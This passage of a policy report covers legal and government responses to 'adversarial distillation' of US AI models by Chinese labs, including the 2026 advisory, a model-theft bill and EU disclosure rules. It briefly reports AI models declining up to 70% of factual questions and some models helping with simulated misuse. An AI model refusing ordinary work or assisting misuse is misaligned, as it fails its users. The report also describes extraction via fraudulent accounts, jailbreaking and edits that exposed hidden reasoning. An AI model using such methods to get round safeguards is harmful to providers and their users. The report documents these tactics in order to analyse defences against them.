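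Intermediaries complicate these cases too. In 2024 a Delaware jury found that the travel company Booking.com had broken the law by inducing another firm to access restricted parts of Ryanair's website. The judge later overturned the verdict because Ryanair had not proved the $5,000 of loss that the statute requires for such a claim. Sales lost to a rival's product generally don't count towards this figure, but the cost of investigating the intrusion can.

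The same statute allows criminal charges, but Just Security notes that these would be difficult to enforce against people in China, which is partly why it favours sanctions.

### Anti-circumvention law

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute forbids bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. OpenAI's encryption is plainly a technical lock, but the reasoning traces behind it may not be copyrighted works, because a machine wrote them. OpenAI could point to its own software as the copyrighted work, since people wrote it at least in part, but the operators it accused obtained text, not the software.

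*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) is the nearest precedent. MDY sold a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically and evaded Warden, Blizzard's system for detecting such programs. A federal appeals court held that players did not infringe copyright by breaking the ban on automation. But it also held that MDY had violated section 1201, because Warden controlled access to the sights and sounds the game produced during play. Account checks at an AI company work a little like Warden, but Blizzard's staff had created the game's art and sound, whereas an AI company's staff do not write its model's output.

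The law is also a poor fit for research on AI models. In 2024 researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption to test generative models for bias and other faults. The Office recommended against it, concluding that the researchers' problems came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201.

### European and Chinese law

European law gives stronger protection to people who study a program. Under the EU's Software Directive, anyone entitled to use a copy of a program may observe and test it to learn how it works, even if a contract forbids it. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that copyright does not protect a program's functions, so a competitor could study a licensed copy and write its own program to do the same things. The right to observe and test may not cover Claude, because customers query Anthropic's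 servers and never receive a copy of the model.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive also allows anyone to study and test a publicly available product, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. A contract clause against reverse engineering can create such a duty, so a European trade-secret claim may depend on the contract as well. The EU's separate database right is unlikely to help a lab, because the Court of Justice held in a 2004 case about horse-racing fixtures that it protects investment in collecting existing material, not in creating new data.

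In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised, and that this infringed copyright. The lyrics had human authors, so the reasoning would extend to a student model that memorised Claude's answers only if somebody owned the copyright in those answers.

The EU's AI Act may help provide evidence of distillation, because it requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template, developers state whether they used AI-generated data, with distillation given as an example, and name the models that produced the data if those models are on the market. A developer that left out a teacher model would risk a penalty from regulators, but the omission would not give the teacher's owner a right to damages.

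Chinese law might also give an American lab a claim. The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 15, 2025, bars a business from committing fraud or evading technical controls to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition. Using false accounts could well count as fraud. The lab would still have to persuade a Chinese court that answers generated on request are data it "holds", and that the accused company received them.

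In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, against a competitor that had copied a model Douyin trained to turn users' faces into comic-style drawings. The competitor's model had nearly the same structure and parameters as Douyin's, and the court treated the structure and parameters of Douyin's model as a competitive interest protected by unfair-competition law. Unlike the copied model in this case, a student model trained only on text would not have its teacher's parameters.

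The Beijing Internet Court ruled in 2023 that a person who made an image with the AI program Stable Diffusion owned the copyright to it, because they had chosen the prompts and settings. If Chinese courts applied this reasoning to text, the distiller who wrote the prompts would have a better claim to Claude's answers than Anthropic would.

### The charge of inconsistency

Critics of the American labs say the labs were the first to use other people's work without permission. The labs trained their models on web text without asking the people who wrote it, and authors and publishers are suing them for it. Elon Musk, who has admitted to some distillation at xAI, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale" after its accusations in February, according to Just Security.

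Just Security replies that the two kinds of conduct are not equivalent, because the accused Chinese labs allegedly used fraudulent accounts to get around restrictions, and because American courts can hold American labs responsible for infringement. It also argues that the government's national security interest doesn't depend on whether the companies behaved well. The national security argument may justify government action, but it doesn't support a private claim.

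Disguise is the best basis for distinguishing the cases. A company can consistently believe that anyone may learn from lawfully obtained text and that nobody may lie to obtain it. Breach of contract distinguishes them less well because, as Just Security acknowledges, many websites' terms also forbade scraping. The difference in remedies gives the authors a better chance of compensation, but it doesn't make the original taking any more acceptable.

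An objection to how a lab gathered its own training data would probably not defeat its contract claim in an American court. A judge can refuse an injunction to a company with "unclean hands", but the misconduct normally has to relate closely to the dispute. How Anthropic obtained books has little to do with whether Moonshot lied to open accounts. The objection has more force in copyright, because it would be awkward for a lab that defends its own training as fair use to argue that training on its model's answers is unfair.

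Anthropic also faces an accusation similar to its own. In June 2025 Reddit sued it, alleging that it had broken Reddit's terms by training on users' posts and that its software had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked such visits. Anthropic disputes the claims. If it persuaded a court that copyright law overrides Reddit's terms, Moonshot could cite that ruling to challenge Anthropic's terms.

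## Government measures and industry norms

A lawsuit can do little to a company with no staff or assets in the United States, so American labs have also turned to the US government. During 2026, the government issued a policy memorandum and a security advisory, threatened sanctions, and restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. It has not made distillation itself illegal.

### The April memorandum

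On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House sent federal departments a memorandum, NSTM-4, on the "adversarial distillation" of American models. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* describes the memorandum's target as industrial-scale campaigns, run mainly from China, that use coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaking to extract a model's capabilities. A university group that queries Claude under its own name doesn't fit that description, nor does an American company that distils a competitor's model.

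The government promised to tell American AI companies what it knows about the campaigns and the people running them, help the companies coordinate, and develop best practices with them. It also promised to "explore a range of measures" against the foreign actors, as quoted by Just Security, but that wording does not commit it to any specific measure.

The memorandum did not create an offence or restrict the publication or use of open models. But Kratsios wrote that there is "nothing open about supposedly open models" derived from malicious exploitation, according to The Decoder. This confuses how a model was trained with how it was released. If Moonshot distilled Claude, that may hurt Kimi K3's reputation, but people can still download the model.

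The State Department reportedly followed up on April 24 by telling American diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander". A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described the memorandum as part of a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's open models.

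The day before the memorandum, Toner had urged senators not to make policy for distillation alone. She listed other ways American AI companies had lost secrets. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, a jury convicted a Google engineer in January 2026 of taking confidential files, and in April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading labs. Anyone who obtained Mercor's files could train on them without prompting Claude.

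Toner also wanted the FBI and intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese companies coordinate their distillation, and to look for internal emails or memos with plans for it. Such documents could show what a lab did with the answers it collected, information that an American provider's logs don't contain.

Another presidential memorandum in June, NSPM-11, also relies on voluntary cooperation. It directs defence officials to work with "willing private-sector companies" on protecting advanced models from theft or replication, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

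### Bills in Congress

The main bill on distillation is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced on April 15. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities in order to train or improve another model. The querying must also do at least one of the following:

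- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits;
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- break terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to develop another model.

Under the bill, a breach of terms is enough to count as an "attack", so a foreign company could commit one even if it used its real name and paid its bills. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado objects that these terms are private contracts, which differ between providers and change often. Maldonado supports the bill but would limit it to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction.

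The bill would protect only closed models with American owners, and only against foreigners. It would not apply to anyone who trained on Kimi's answers, or to xAI, whose owner has admitted to partly distilling OpenAI's technology. Any foreign organisation that carries out such an attack, not just a Chinese one, would count as an "entity of concern", so a French start-up that broke OpenAI's terms could face the same penalties as Moonshot.

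Under the bill, officials may infer a customer's purpose from the volume and coordination of its queries, their focus on particular abilities, and how their timing fits another model's development. Anthropic used much the same signs in its February accusations. Some of these signs are weak evidence by themselves, and the bill doesn't specify how many signs officials would need.

If the bill became law, the State Department would have 180 days to identify the attackers and the resellers that helped them, and would then publish a list of the attackers. A government committee would vote on adding companies to the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which Americans may not export certain goods and technology without a licence. In the version first introduced, that vote would cover only attacks made after the first assessment, so a lab could avoid it by stopping its attacks. The president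 could also freeze a company's American property, including for earlier attacks, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the legal basis for most American sanctions.

The public might learn little about the evidence. The State Department could not publish a provider's confidential information without the provider's permission. Maldonado worries that the list would rest on accusers' claims that nobody else had checked, and wants a public summary of the evidence for each name. Just Security expects the official assessments to clarify how much each lab depends on distillation. That would be very useful, but the bill as introduced calls for information on methods, numbers of attacks and consequences for the United States, and doesn't specifically call for a measure of each lab's dependence.

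The bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, has also tried to attach it to a larger bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). A separate bipartisan proposal would have NIST, the government's standards institute, write guidance on distillation attacks, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

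Other bills concern Chinese models regardless of how they were trained. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on one that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals to keep Chinese models out of government. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would bar federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would stop the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu. Neither was law when Zhou wrote in mid-October.

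Section 1651 could affect American developers more than the bill on model theft would, because it also covers models "substantially derived" from the banned ones, including by distillation. Nvidia's latest Nemotron models, which Lambert describes as largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, might well be covered. Inkling is a harder case because Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to help write its first fine-tuning examples, and nobody has measured how much those examples contributed. A Pentagon supplier would have to judge that contribution, which the labs have not settled.

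### The September advisory

The advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on September 8 is much more specific than NSTM-4. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the allegation against each company.

| Company | Alleged conduct |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024 |
| Moonshot | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT models, from mid-2025, to build Kimi |
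| Alibaba | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen |
| MiniMax | Extracted reasoning traces and data for reinforcement learning, and tried to manipulate Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code |
| StepFun | Extracted reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies named models from four American companies and left out Xiaomi, which Anthropic accused in its September report, so they did not simply repeat Anthropic's accusations. Their information could still have come mostly from American providers, since each provider can see only the traffic to its own models.

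The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them, and "likely" weakens it further. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected them.

The advisory adds that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. The figure therefore understates the full cost of building the model, whether or not DeepSeek distilled other companies' models.

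The agencies recommend that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way to find out. In April, the analyst Kyle Chan had pointed out in an Associated Press story carried by Newsday that unauthorised distillation is hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

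The harm from altering answers depends on how certain a provider is before it acts. Most accounts that failed the first test used by Larch, the invented provider, were innocent, so altering all their answers would mainly harm honest customers. If Larch waited until a second, independent test agreed, only 249 innocent accounts would get worse answers. Even then, someone comparing Claude with another model might unknowingly publish results based on altered answers.

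### Threats of sanctions and a rule on chips

Before the dispute over Kimi K3, the administration had considered putting Chinese labs on the Entity List because of risks from their open models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead linked the threat of listing to conduct, writing that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft. Axios took the administration's comments to mean that it wanted to be tough on China without giving up open AI development.

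Beijing warned that it would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead with its threatened AI sanctions, the state newspaper China Daily reported on July 27 in *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

The United States had not put any organisation on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October, according to Zhou, and no such listing was publicly known by early December. A listing might achieve little. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu, one of the accused companies, in January 2025, saying it had helped China's military modernise, and according to the agencies Zhipu later distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude. The list restricts what Americans may export to a company but doesn't stop them from downloading its models, so Hugging Face could still run Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate its own break-in.

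Sanctions under IEEPA would be more severe. Just Security notes that they would affect payments, hosting and licensing, and raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese open models. Cursor, for instance, uses Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI under a commercial partnership that Moonshot authorised. If the government blocked dealings with Moonshot, the two American companies would have to end or renegotiate it.

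A less direct measure, a Commerce Department rule on computing power, may already be having more effect. On November 19 it began requiring licences for Chinese companies to access large amounts of advanced American computing power in data centres abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed people, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

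The same report says that Z.ai missed its plan to release GLM-5.5 in November. One anonymous person blamed this partly on American labs' better defences against distillation. If that is true, Z.ai had been relying on answers from American models, which would be evidence that those answers help it build its own. But the claim has only one source, and a team that is late for several reasons may find it convenient to blame a competitor. Z.ai did release the smaller GLM-5.4 on November 23, and says it performs as well as models three or four times its size.

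### What competing labs can share

The Frontier Model Forum's members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it is the obvious place for them to share information. The Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives as its main safety concern that a student model can acquire another model's abilities without its safeguards. For example, the student might learn to write code that could be used in attacks but not learn when to refuse.

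The Forum counts distillation under a permissive open licence as authorised, regardless of how the teacher model was trained. Kimi K2.5's licence permits training on its outputs, so Thinking Machines' use of them was authorised, even if Moonshot built K2.5 with answers taken from Claude against Anthropic's terms. Under this definition, a lab could acquire another lab's capabilities through authorised distillation by waiting for someone else to distil them into an open model.

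The members share some information about distillation, but their lawyers advise them to limit it because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. It would be useful to share the technical signs of a fraudulent account network and descriptions of new methods, ideally while a campaign is under way. According to Just Security, a court would probably allow narrow exchanges of this kind under the "rule of reason", which means weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But a company can't be sure of that in advance, and Toner heard in private conversations that legal departments prefer caution.

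The government has removed this kind of doubt before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and Congress wrote similar protection into a 2015 law. AI companies already use that law to share some information about distillation, although it was due to expire on September 30, 2026. Toner and Just Security have both called for the government to confirm that defending against distillation is also allowed.

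The companies' lawyers have some reason to be careful. If Anthropic tells OpenAI that a group of payment cards belongs to a fraudulent reseller, OpenAI can check its own records and decide what to do, but if the three largest providers agreed which organisations to refuse, they could shut a competitor out of the market on evidence it never sees. Any guidance would need to let companies share information about fraud without letting them agree on whom to refuse.

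Anthropic acted on its own in October. According to Zhou, it stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation in ways that exposed Claude's reasoning, and stopped older Claude models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. It also reduced suspected distillers' usage limits in stages, and charged for some malicious requests even if they returned nothing useful. Anthropic says these steps cut extractable reasoning by 90% to 99%, and that it banned tens of thousands of accounts.

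Anthropic also says its new detector wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of cases. If that rate applies to accounts, a provider with 5 million honest customers could flag almost 5,000 of them. Anthropic acknowledges that the measures may disrupt legitimate users.

It asked other American providers to adopt similar defences, since distillers would otherwise move to the least protected service. DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly made such a move when they turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, has suggested that such defences could reduce the need for the government to intervene in open models.

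### Rules that make developers name their sources

Governments could also require developers to disclose which models they trained on. The most detailed such rule is the European Union's requirement that developers summarize their training content. It has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and models already available by then, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some other paperwork, but not from this summary.

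A developer must name any models on the market that produced its synthetic data and describe any others it used, such as its own unreleased models. It must also say whether the data were text, images or something else. These requirements also cover data that someone else generated on the developer's behalf. The template doesn't require the developer to say how much data each model supplied or whether the model's owner gave permission.

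If every lab answered fully, outsiders could trace a model's teachers from one summary to the next. Inkling's summary would list Kimi K2.5 and the other teachers that Thinking Machines left out of its announcement, and K2.5's would list whatever models Moonshot used. But some model-generated text could go unidentified. A lab that bought Claude conversations from a reseller might list them only as third-party data, because it did not generate them itself. Text by Claude that a lab collected from the web would appear under web scraping, where large companies list the main sites they used but not which model wrote the text.

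A lab that publicly denies distilling Claude is unlikely to name Claude in its summary, but a false summary would give regulators something to investigate. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's guidelines also say that anyone who modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties for those changes if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that Kimi accounted for about a quarter of the computing spent on Composer 2. That means Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing as the original, or nine times the threshold. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU and it counts as a general-purpose model, Cursor would have to publish a summary of the training data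 it added.

Many modifications that matter in a distillation dispute would fall below the threshold. By the earlier estimate, fine-tuning K3 on 19 billion tokens of Claude's answers would take about $5.7 \times 10^{21}$ operations. The lowest threshold in the guidelines, which applies when a modifier can't find out how much computing went into the original model, is a third of $10^{23}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$. A company that downloaded K3 and fine-tuned it on all those answers would use about a sixth of that amount, so this rule would not require it to disclose them publicly.

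Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of generative AI to publish a description of their training data, including whether they used synthetic data. The law doesn't require them to name the models that generated the synthetic data.

Elsewhere, disclosure is mostly voluntary. On Hugging Face, a developer can fill in a field on a model's card to name the base model and say whether the new one is a fine-tuned, merged or compressed version. This helps people find derived models, but there is no standard field for a teacher, the model whose outputs were used to train the new one. Developers who want to credit a teacher have to name it in the card's text or include it in the new model's name, as DeepSeek did. A teacher field would be easy to add and would help honest developers even if others left it blank.

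### Testing a competitor's model

Labs routinely test each other's models to see how their own compare. No industry-wide code governs this, so the limits come mainly from each provider's terms of service and from what competitors will tolerate.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with the other's consent, and both published their results on August 27. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies relaxed some of the external filters that customers normally encounter so that the testers could see more of the models' own behavior.

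OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models declined far less often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. Both companies thus learned about weaknesses that a tester with different methods could find more easily.

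Each company had agreed to the tests, so it knew who was querying its models and why. Without such an agreement, a tester who sends thousands of unusual prompts can look much like a distiller. But the exercise is a precedent only for testing how models behave. Neither company examined the other's weights or training data, and the tests were not designed to identify whose outputs either company had trained its models on.

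A few weeks before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' models was standard in the industry. Anthropic agreed to keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests. Both companies therefore accepted that labs may test each other's models, but they disagreed about how to apply that rule. The disagreement is understandable, since OpenAI can use a test that finds where Claude writes better code to decide what to improve in its own models.

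Independent researchers have less bargaining power. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, in which labs would promise not to sue or ban anyone who studies their models in good faith and follows rules for reporting flaws. Security researchers already have a norm of telling a company about a weakness before publishing it, as Panfilov and colleagues did with the one that exposed hidden reasoning. A similar norm for provenance tests might give an accused lab time to reply before a claim like Ko's about Solar Open spreads.

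### Disagreements over enforcement

Anthropic and OpenAI want stronger action against the companies they accuse, and Ryan Fedasiuk, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, also favours stricter enforcement. Just Security proposes starting with the Entity List and moving on to IEEPA sanctions if the campaigns continue. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* calls for the government to connect its response to controls on advanced chips.

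Uren doubts in Lawfare that the United States has enough leverage to change how Chinese AI developers behave, or that it would risk its relations with China to try. Supporters of sanctions reply that a threat can be useful even if nobody carries it out. Just Security suggests that the government could hold back if the labs gave up their fraudulent accounts and made commitments that others could verify. But verification would be difficult. Anthropic could see whether suspicious traffic fell, but not whether a lab was buying saved conversations from a reseller or training on answers it already had.

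The White House is trying to punish covert extraction without attacking open models. The distinction is sound in principle but hard to apply through sanctions, which the government would impose on companies rather than on particular batches of data. Sanctioning Moonshot for using false accounts would also disrupt American businesses that use Kimi openly and under licence. Exempting those businesses could limit the damage but would also weaken the sanctions.

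Others would not restrict distillation. Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, favours allowing American open-weight labs to distil. That could help them compete with Chinese open models, which many American developers use because no American open model is as good. It would also address the complaint that the big labs trained on other people's work and then forbade anyone to train on theirs.

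But if American open-weight labs were allowed to distill closed models, it would be hard to keep foreign labs from benefiting too. Once an American lab published the weights of a model distilled from Claude, Moonshot could download it, read its token probabilities and train on as many of its answers as it liked. Moonshot would not need false accounts, and Anthropic would have no logs of the queries. Closed labs would also have less reason to pay for the next advance if any domestic competitor could use it immediately. How much this matters depends on how much ability distillation transfers, which remains uncertain.

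Researchers fear that the crackdown will cut off their access to the models they study. They often do things that resemble distillation, such as sending many similar prompts, asking for reasoning or training small models on the answers. Maldonado wants Congress to add explicit protections to the model-theft bill for academic research, open-source development and security testing.

A broad exemption for researchers would attract impostors, since Anthropic says fraudulent customers have exploited educational accounts and security research programmes more than most other types of account. Providers could instead check researchers' identities and agree with them in advance on what the researchers will collect, much as OpenAI and Anthropic did with each other. That would protect researchers at well-known institutions better than independent ones, and it would let a company decide who may investigate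 its own models.
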